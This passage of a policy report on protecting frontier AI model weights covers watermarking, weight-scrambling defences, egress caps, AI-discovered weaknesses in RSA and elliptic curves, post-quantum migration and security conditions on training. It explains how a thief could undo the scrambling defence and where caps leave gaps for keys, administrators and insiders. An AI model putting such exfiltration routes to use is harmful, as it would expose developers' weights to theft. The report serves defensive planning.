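*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tests whether the developer can alter the weights to slow a thief. One method trains the model a little further so that its weights form fewer patterns that compression can exploit. This made a 1.5-billion-weight model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would lengthen a 59-day theft to between 61 and 65 days.

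Another method keeps changing the weights while they are in use. Parts of a model depend only on the product of two sets of weights, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 give the same answer. The developer can regularly change both sets in ways that cancel out, so the model works as before but pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. The researchers found that a thief who knew about the defence could convert the pieces back to a common form. They repaired one layer of a model this way with little effort, although relearning all the layers at once was much harder. The method may make theft harder, but a developer should not rely on it.

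The researchers considered forensic watermarking the most promising of the three. The developer makes tiny changes to many of the weights in each copy of the model, and together these changes encode when and where it made the copy. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip, and the mark remained fully readable after the researchers trained the model further. They did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. Compressing the weights to about one bit each might also damage the mark, even if the thief did not know it was there.

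If each site's copy of the weights has its own watermark, the developer can use the mark on a stolen copy to work out which site lost the model and roughly when, and so where to look for the intruder. The watermark does not prevent theft, and the developer has to obtain the stolen file to read it. That may be possible if a criminal puts the model up for sale, but is much less likely if an intelligence agency runs it in secret. In an international pause, inspectors who found an undeclared model could use the mark to show where it came from.

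### Traffic that the cap misses

Data centres send out finished models as well as answers to customers. A 2-terabyte transfer is normal on the links that carry these models to the sites that serve customers, and a cap based on customers' traffic would block it.

At the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings. Anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted drives. This is practical for delivering finished models because the developer releases only a few a year, and a courier who delivers 2 terabytes in ten hours averages 56 megabytes a second.

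Limiting outbound traffic is much less practical for a training run spread over several sites, which have to keep exchanging model updates. If two sites sent each other an update the size of the model once a minute, each would need to send about 270 gigabits a second, and an intruder who could divert that traffic would have a complete copy within a minute. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day on physical drives.

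The rest of the secure network can still connect its sites through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with this protection. A developer at a lower security level will probably continue using fast links, but it can keep them closed except when two people have approved a transfer to a named destination. At 10 gigabits a second, each transfer would require the link to be open for about half an hour.

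Administrators' connections are easier to overlook. Staff log in remotely to repair machines, and the machines send out backups and fault records. If any of this goes over a separate connection without a cap, capping customers' traffic achieves very little. Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on verification, point out that an employee with valid credentials could copy a complete model to outside storage. Checking and capping the answers sent to customers would not catch that, so the developer has to cap and log administrators' connections too.

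An intruder who has already copied an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage site no longer needs to get 2 terabytes out of the data centre, only the key, which is typically 32 bytes. No usable cap on outbound data is tight enough to stop that, so the key has to stay in hardware that never releases it.

The method fails for other small secrets for the same reason. A company may train a private add-on for an open-weight model, and the add-on can be as small as 10 to 200 megabytes. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that a team of about 20 people generates 0.7 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. At that rate, the add-on could leave in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

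Someone with physical access to the machines may be able to steal weights without using the network. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a team of corporate spies at one of the big cloud companies could take weights from servers in that company's buildings, though no such theft has come to light. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights as the eighth most important project in AI security. Putting the cap inside such a module would limit people in the building as well as intruders on the network.

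## Replacing cryptography that AI may break

The encryption and digital signatures that protect model weights depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of this mathematics. The US government and the largest technology companies now want everyone to replace older methods years earlier than planned, but have not said publicly which of these methods are weak.

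### The cryptography around a model

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. Symmetric ciphers are fast, so developers use them, usually one called AES, for anything large. A 256-bit AES key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try.

Two machines that use AES must first agree on a secret key, often over a network that other people can watch. Public-key cryptography lets them do this without revealing the key. Each machine has a private key, which it never shares, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which a machine creates with its private key and others check with its public key.

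| Job | Usual method | Type of cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights and network traffic | AES | Symmetric |
| Agreeing on a key for a connection | Elliptic curves | Public-key |
| Protecting the key to a stored copy | AES, RSA or elliptic curves | Either |
| Signing software, updates and staff logins | RSA or elliptic curves | Public-key |
| Signing a chip's attestation | RSA or elliptic curves | Public-key |

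RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Its public key includes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who could factor that product could calculate the private key. A small product such as 3,233 is easy to factor into 53 × 61, but a typical RSA product has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Suppose machines in two data centres want to agree on a key, starting from a public point G. The first picks a secret whole number a and sends aG, which is G added to itself a times. The second picks b and sends bG. Each multiplies what it receives by its own secret number:

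a(bG) = b(aG) = abG

Both machines now have the same point, which they turn into an AES key. An eavesdropper has seen G, aG and bG, but needs a or b to compute that point. On a good 256-bit curve, the best published method of finding either takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

AES cannot make up for a weak key exchange. Someone who works out the secret number *a* can calculate the AES key and read the traffic without attacking AES. A stored copy is exposed in the same way if the backup system encrypts the copy's AES key with an RSA or elliptic-curve public key.

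A large enough quantum computer could solve both of these problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 NIST published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks from such a machine. The main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, replace RSA and elliptic curves. AES can stay, because a quantum computer would help an attacker much less against it.

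### The RSA records

In September 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA number, 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models, and used idle machines.

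The agents' contribution was better engineering of a known method. For numbers this large the standard method is the number field sieve, and the work it takes to factor a number n grows roughly as

e^(1.923 × ∛(ln n × (ln ln n)²))

The table uses this formula to compare key lengths.

| Length of the RSA number | Work compared with 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | About a seventh |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times |
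| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times |
| 3,072 bits | 130 quadrillion times |

Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which is plausible at 30 times the work. A developer should therefore remove any that remain in old equipment. But nobody will break 2,048-bit keys by adding chips; that would require a better method. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned that month that AI might find one.

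### The December warnings

AI companies were already making progress in private, according to an Axios article of 6 December that interstice (2026) copied to the forum LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The matter had been developing since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

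On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that one of them describes a faster way to solve certain lattice problems than any people had devised, though Anthropic said it does not work against real systems. Outside cryptographers agreed that it does not threaten cryptography in use, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). But Anthropic said the result left it "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

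Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It called these discoveries, along with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

The same day, the NSA issued a much calmer joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies told the public that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call to move quickly, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

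The two messages are compatible. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), by the maintainer of the Go programming language's cryptography library, suggests that an attack might already be possible but so expensive that few organisations could afford it. If so, most people have little to fear for now, but a frontier AI developer still has reason to worry, because its weights are among the few targets that might justify the expense.

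On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so software will stay vulnerable as long as it uses the same algorithm. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

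### What the companies and agencies have kept secret

Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the algorithms or said how much weaker they are than people believed, how an attack works or what it would cost. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. On 3 December NIST said, also without naming any algorithms, that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old standards.

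The best public clue is a passage in the NSA's technical advisory that tells operators which algorithms to look for and singles out elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Those two curves use larger numbers than the common 256-bit curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519, which secure most web connections. Valsorda infers that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. As further evidence, Valsorda points out that the NSA now accepts a widely available key exchange method it previously advised against, which suggests it is in a hurry.

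Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the list reflects a discovery. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without one. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, also note that the new guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the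 NSA had also briefed, confirmed only that the discovery was new and valid.

Cryptographers call a design "broken" once there is an attack that takes clearly less work than the design promised, even if nobody could carry it out. Suppose a very large data centre could perform 10¹⁵ steps of an attack every second.

| Steps needed to find one private key | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸, the published figure for a 256-bit curve | 10 million billion years |
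| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38 years |
| 2⁷⁰ | 2 weeks |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in any of the last three rows, but only the last would let a spy agency read much. Nobody outside a small group knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether the same AI models will soon find a better attack. A developer has to plan without knowing, and it is sensible to assume that 256-bit curves are suspect and that RSA may be too.

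### Traffic recorded now and read later

An attacker can record encrypted data that crosses the network today and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. American agencies have warned about this for years, for example in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). An attacker could steal model weights this way.

1. The developer sends a finished model from the data centre that trained it to one that will serve customers.
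2. The attacker taps the line between them and records everything, including aG, bG and the encrypted file.
3. The recording sits on a drive until somebody finds a practical way to get a from aG.
4. The attacker calculates a, then abG, then the AES key, and decrypts the weights.

Once an attacker has recorded encrypted traffic, the developer can't protect it by deleting its own keys or changing to better cryptography, because the attacker already has everything needed to attack the encryption. The recording is cheap to make and store, and the right traffic isn't hard to find, because a transfer of terabytes between two known data centres stands out even when encrypted.

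Several of the defences in earlier sections don't help against an attacker who can break the cryptography. An egress limit does not count transfers the developer makes deliberately. Two encryption devices in series may use the same elliptic curve to agree on keys, so an attacker who can break that curve can defeat both.

Sending an encrypted drive by courier avoids the problem as long as the key does not travel over a network protected by the old methods. Staff can carry the AES key on another day. This needs no new technology, so a developer could start next week.

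### How soon is soon enough

Cryptographers use a simple test, often named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, to decide whether a replacement will come in time. Let x be how long the data must stay secret, y how long the replacement takes, and z how long it will be before an attacker can break the old method. The data is safe if

x + y < z

The last file protected by the old method is sent just before the replacement is finished, at time y. It has to stay secret for a further x, so the old method must not be broken until after time x + y.

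For weights, x depends on the pace of development. Using the figures from the earlier comparison, x is 6 months in a race, 12 months under pacing and 24 months in a two-year pause. The table adds each of three values of y to x to show how many months from now the current cryptography would have to remain unbroken. The pause column assumes that the pause begins just as the replacement is finished.

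| Time to replace the old cryptography | Race | Pacing | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, for a single link with the developer's own equipment at both ends | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| 7 months, for a whole company | 13 | 19 | 31 |
| 48 months, for a large organisation in no hurry | 54 | 60 | 72 |

The middle row matches the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They had previously expected to take several years. If a practical attack appears in 18 months, that schedule is fast enough in a race, a month too slow under pacing and 13 months too slow in a pause. Taking no more than a month to upgrade the links that carry weights would be fast enough in a race and under pacing, but not in a pause.

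Nobody knows z, so it may help to treat it as a risk. Suppose an attacker is recording the link, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone achieves a practical break. A developer that takes 48 months to replace its cryptography then has a 38 per cent chance of losing a current model this way in a race, and a 47 per cent chance in a pause. Finishing in seven months reduces these to 11 and 24 per cent. The risk is higher in a pause at either speed, but hurrying reduces it by a similar amount in both cases, 27 percentage points in a race and 23 in a pause. On these figures, a racer and a supporter of pausing have almost equally good reasons to hurry.

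If a pause begins today, the current best model has already crossed the network. If somebody recorded that transfer, the developer can only hope that no practical attack on the encryption appears before the pause ends.

Faster AI progress should bring better mathematical methods sooner, so a race shortens z as well as x. A pause on new models would slow this mathematical progress but not stop it, because the models that found the weaknesses already exist and the companies think computing power may be all they lack. Work on quantum computers would also continue unless the agreement covered it.

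A model that could help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after it stops being the best, so x, the time it must stay secret, might be longer than any of these periods, perhaps ten years or more. Even an immediate switch then fails the test unless the old cryptography lasts another decade. The only remedy is to stop sending such a model over vulnerable links.

### Moving to new algorithms

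The NSA's three steps are to list the cryptography in use, assess the risk, and then replace the most important parts first.

The list covers every place where a system agrees on keys, signs something or checks a signature. Each entry needs the algorithm, the key length and the supplier responsible for changing it. An AI developer's list covers the links between its sites, the keys to stored copies, staff logins, software updates, and the chips and network devices that check signatures when they start up. It also covers the cryptography used by cloud companies and other suppliers, which the developer may not control. A forgotten backup link with an old key exchange can expose the same weights as the main link.

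Key exchange on links that carry weights is the first cryptography to replace, largely because attackers can record each transfer now and read it later if they break the key exchange. Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because an attacker can't forge a login until the signature method is broken. But signature methods are often built into hardware that takes years to replace, so that work also has to start early.

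**Key exchange.** Most organisations can begin with a hybrid, which agrees on one secret with an elliptic curve and a second with ML-KEM, and mixes the two into a single AES key. An attacker has to break both methods to get it. ML-KEM relies on a problem that resembles school algebra. The public key contains a grid of numbers A and a list of numbers b, where

b = As + e

Here s is the secret and e is a list of small random errors. Nobody has published a practical way to solve the equations for s in the most widely used version, which has 768 unknowns, though anyone could solve them if there were no errors.

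A hybrid is therefore a reasonable response to doubts about either type of mathematics. The ML-KEM half still protects the traffic if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, and the curve half may still protect it if lattices turn out to be weak, which Anthropic now considers slightly more likely. The NSA accepts hybrids in its new advisory, and Valsorda recommends X25519MLKEM768 for ordinary secure connections because so much software already supports it.

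The developer should also find the stored copies whose AES keys it has protected with RSA or elliptic curves. It can re-encrypt those keys with a new method in a few minutes, without re-encrypting the terabytes of weights, but this does not protect any copy that an intruder has already taken.

Someone who can forge signatures could attack without first recording any encrypted traffic. They could send the developer's servers a fake software update that passes as genuine, or log in as an administrator. They could also forge an attestation, the signed proof that a chip is running approved software. The developer's system would then encrypt the weights for the attacker and send them.

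ML-DSA is the main replacement. Until equipment can use it, the NSA allows 3,072-bit RSA or the P-384 curve. Valsorda would treat both as temporary, because attacks tend to improve.

Replacing signatures takes longer than changing a key exchange because each machine has a built-in list of root certificates, the public keys it relies on to verify all the others. Hurst explains that a machine that trusts both a new post-quantum root and the old root will still accept a forgery made with the old one. The developer therefore benefits from adding the new root only after it has removed the old one from every machine.

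Some devices will never accept a new root of trust. A chip's signing keys and checks may be built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that replacing them can mean replacing the device. A developer that bought tens of thousands of such chips this year can't throw them away, but it can keep them behind other controls and require more than a machine's attestation before sending it weights. It can also require quantum-resistant algorithms in its next order. Suppliers will have to offer them anyway, because new purchases for US national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

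The lattice papers show that the new standards might also need replacing one day. Cryptographic agility is the ability to swap algorithms without rebuilding a system. It requires spare memory and processing power, because new methods can be much bulkier. An ML-DSA signature is 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a supplier to demonstrate an algorithm swap before they buy. If the swap requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

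Governments set their main deadlines before the December warnings. In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) announced that agencies would have to move high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. Vought (2026) passed the order on to agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NCSC still advises British organisations to finish their most important work by January 2031, and recommends a measured approach for most systems. By the timing test, these dates may suit data that loses its value quickly or that nobody would pay much to read, but they look far too late for a frontier developer's links.

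Official deadlines are also a poor guide to when the work will be finished. The US government told its agencies to add signatures to their internet domain names by December 2009, but Hurst notes that nearly 17 years later, NIST can still find federal domains without them.

### Asking the labs to stop looking

The government has also tried to limit the research that found the weaknesses. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic paused its work in October and Google in November. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work in this field, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal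 requirements.

Supporters of the restrictions point out that a method of breaking common encryption would be very useful to a hostile state, and that the companies might not be able to keep it secret. American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, according to Axios. The worry is serious because the companies are reportedly at or just below SL3, and a mathematical method, like other know-how, is much easier to smuggle out than a file of weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research is done and who sees the results.

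Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do research that American ones are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people trust cryptography because it has survived attempts to break it. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months this year, which supports that argument.

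A pause also leaves defenders less time. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers would find a given weakness 90 days after American ones, a 60-day pause reduces the warning to 30 days. But if a spy copies the American discovery on the day it is made, China has it 90 days sooner.

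Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a leak is. If a day of warning is worth as much as a day's delay in the attack, the research does more good than harm as long as the chance of an immediate leak is below 50%. That chance depends on how the company does the work. A few researchers on an isolated network are much less likely to let a discovery leak than a large team sharing it over the company's ordinary messaging system.

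A middle course is to continue the research in tight secrecy and tell defenders what to replace without revealing how the attack works. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings and are withholding the methods. The advice to defenders has been the weak point so far, because they have had to guess which algorithms on the NSA's list are affected. Naming those algorithms would give attackers a hint about where to look, but specialists have already drawn their own conclusions from the list, while an engineer at a hospital or a small AI company may not have.

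Security clearances would also have drawbacks. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A right to see findings first also gives the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, a chance to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. Limits on customers will help only until open-weight models, which have no such limits, catch up.

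A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute before replacing its cryptography. The research will probably turn up more weaknesses in the old methods if it resumes, and if it stays on hold, foreign researchers may find them first, leaving developers with less warning or none. Nor does the developer have to settle the disagreement between Valsorda and Hurst about what the NSA knows, since both recommend starting with hybrid key exchange. If the discoveries turn out to have no practical use, the developer will have done a few years early what the threat of quantum computers already required.

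Soghoian points out that changing important systems too quickly can take them down, and fears a rushed version of the worldwide Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing. A developer can reduce that risk by starting with the few links that carry model weights, where it controls both ends and can test the change one link at a time. Certificates and customers' connections involve far more machines, many owned by other people, so they need a slower schedule and a way to switch back if something fails.

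## Making security a condition of training and release

A developer can know which security controls a model needs and still train it before those controls are ready, because the model earns money and the controls mostly don't. A rule can remove that choice by making security a condition of training. Anthropic adopted such a rule for itself in November 2026.

### Anthropic's delay

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

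Amodei said he could extend the delay past January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by then, CyberScoop reported. Ending the delay therefore depends on progress as well as the date, though Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, describes how Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company is fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted groups of machines for its sensitive models, and replacing outside software with its own. The restricted machines and in-house software resemble controls that RAND expects only at its upper security levels.

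The delay will hardly slow AI development. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would recover some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it.

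Anthropic's other new restriction has a larger effect on that measure because it applies to every new frontier model, while the six-week delay happens once. The company will wait 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

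Security depends on how much protection is in place when there are new weights to steal. Anthropic's engineers get six more weeks to prepare, in exchange for a delay of two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. That is 14 to 21 days of security work for each day of delay, which even someone committed to racing might accept.

Anthropic's public schedule shows how much a six-week delay could matter. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals, sets 1 July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its internal systems. If a six-month training run for the new model had begun in mid-November, the finished weights would have existed from mid-May, more than six weeks before the target. With the delay, they would exist from about the end of June. If training takes four months, the delay shortens the gap from about 15 weeks to nine. The real gap is longer in both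 cases because the snapshots saved during training need protecting sooner.

If the chance of theft is 2 per cent a month, as assumed earlier, six fewer weeks of exposure avoids a risk of just under 3 per cent. That is modest, but nobody can undo a theft, and the delay does little harm. The delay doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has, though the same engineers may make those more secure too.

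One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. Outsiders cannot settle this from an announcement, but they could learn more from evidence that the restricted machines exist and hold the new model.

### Three ways to write the rule

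A law or company policy can set a date for reaching a security level, require the level once a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, or forbid training or release until the level is in place.

To compare them, suppose the necessary security level takes 18 months to build and a model takes six months to train. The developer starts the security work today, except under the capability test, where it waits for the result. Without a security condition, the model would be finished in 12 months if AI advances quickly, or in 30 months if it advances slowly.

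| Rule | Model due in 12 months | Model due in 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| A date 18 months from now | Exposed for 6 months | Protected; controls ready 12 months early |
| A test of the finished model | Exposed for 18 months | Exposed for 18 months |
| No release until the level is met | Exposed for 6 months; released 6 months late | Protected; no delay |
| No training until the level is met | Protected; finished 12 months late | Protected; no delay |

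**A fixed date** is easy to plan for, since engineers can order buildings and chips to meet it, but it comes too late if AI advances faster than expected. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, months before the July hardening target. If AI advances more slowly than expected, the developer pays for protection it doesn't yet need.

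Companies also postpone planned security work. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, records that the company planned to finish the first phase of an extreme-security trial by 15 May 2026. It moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could work on the general hardening. The delay was sensible, and a strict legal deadline might have prevented it. But a deadline that a company can move whenever it has a good reason gives outsiders little assurance.

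People who want to develop AI as fast as possible can accept a deadline for security measures because training continues whether or not the developer meets it. Skeptics would probably accept a deadline for cheap controls, but not for SL5. People who want a pause gain little from a deadline because the developer can train any number of models before it arrives.

**A capability test** spares the developer the expense of security work if a dangerous model never comes, so people who doubt the danger have the most reason to favor it. But a developer can test a model only after at least partly training it, when there are already weights to steal. Testing an earlier, weaker model can start the security work sooner. If that test gave 12 months' warning, the exposure in the table would fall from 18 months to six.

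The threshold is also hard to define. In its main policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the usual gain is

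3 × 3 = 9 times

and a doubled rate packs two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI could do much of the research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace steady. This may be a reasonable test for runaway progress, but it is a poor measure of what a thief would gain. A stolen model would speed up the thief's research just as much whether or not its owner was short of chips.

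Developers can also game a measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but point out that a model could be very capable without ever producing the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit. A security threshold based on a single score would have the same weakness.

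A ban on training gives the strongest protection. A ban on release still leaves the finished weights on the developer's own machines, where an intruder can steal them, though it reduces the number of copies because the developer doesn't have to send the model to data centres around the world. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. That protects the public from misuse of those models more than it protects the weights.

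If AI advances quickly, a training ban causes long delays, which tempt the developer to lower the standard. In May 2025, the month it introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those protections had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that criminals were more likely to misuse the model by jailbreaking it than by stealing it. The argument may be right, but a rule is weak if the company it binds can change the standard just before it applies.

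Amodei's November essay proposes letting a government agency block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power, but expects their judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is so immature. His group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow frontier AI development more predictably, but would not by itself require anyone to secure model weights.

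A racer could accept a short training ban that binds every serious competitor, but would be unlikely to accept one that stops American companies for a year while Chinese ones continue. A supporter of pacing gets a slowdown that ends when the security work is finished. A supporter of a pause would welcome the delay but worry that it would end too soon, because a company with excellent security may still not know how to make its next model safe.

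The three forms work better together. A near-term deadline suits the controls up to SL3, which people with very different fears already want. Early capability tests can trigger the slower work for SL4 and SL5. A training ban can cover the last step, with the standard written before anyone has a model waiting. Most of the preparation would then happen before the ban applies, so delays should be closer to Anthropic's six weeks than to the table's 12 months.

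### What the companies have promised

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability without adequate protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

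| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep at least its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new types | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of misuse | Roughly SL4 |
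| Automate AI research | Complete research projects on extreme security; monitor all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

The third column's requirements are much stricter than the second's, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to them unilaterally. Even they stop at about SL4 for a model that automates AI research, though such a model may need SL5. Anthropic would also let countries and companies under a credible safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. That would save money, but it depends on the regime catching any member that cheats.

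Anthropic still promises to delay models that can automate AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies when a close competitor can't make that case, which is when a developer has most reason to skip precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

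Anthropic's practical work has moved faster than its promises. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, was testing how much they slowed its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done much less on the accompanying physical security. It had also built a working check that outputs come from a particular set of weights, similar to the verification method described earlier.

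The other two companies' 2025 frameworks also start from capability thresholds. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, because SL2 doesn't cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. DeepMind's framework recommended SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it.

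OpenAI's framework required security controls for models it rated "High" in capability. For the next rating, "Critical", it called for halting further development until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. Nevo objects that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete measure or benchmark, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. The framework listed general practices, such as restricting access and commissioning independent audits, but did not specify which attackers those practices had to stop.

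### What the law requires

No American state requires a developer to reach a particular security level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company could comply by honestly describing SL2 protections and keeping to them. If it wanted to weaken its framework, it would mainly have to publish the change and its reasons.

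SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a state quietly copied a model to speed up its own research, the developer might never have to report it. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for federal law, would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights and any malicious change to them. Legislators could easily make this improvement, which would give governments a record of thefts and attempts at tampering without forcing anyone to slow down.

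New York modelled its RAISE Act closely on the Californian law. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Those fines are small compared with the cost of keeping out nation-state attackers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028. Audits make it harder for a company to depart from its published standard, but the company still largely chooses that standard.

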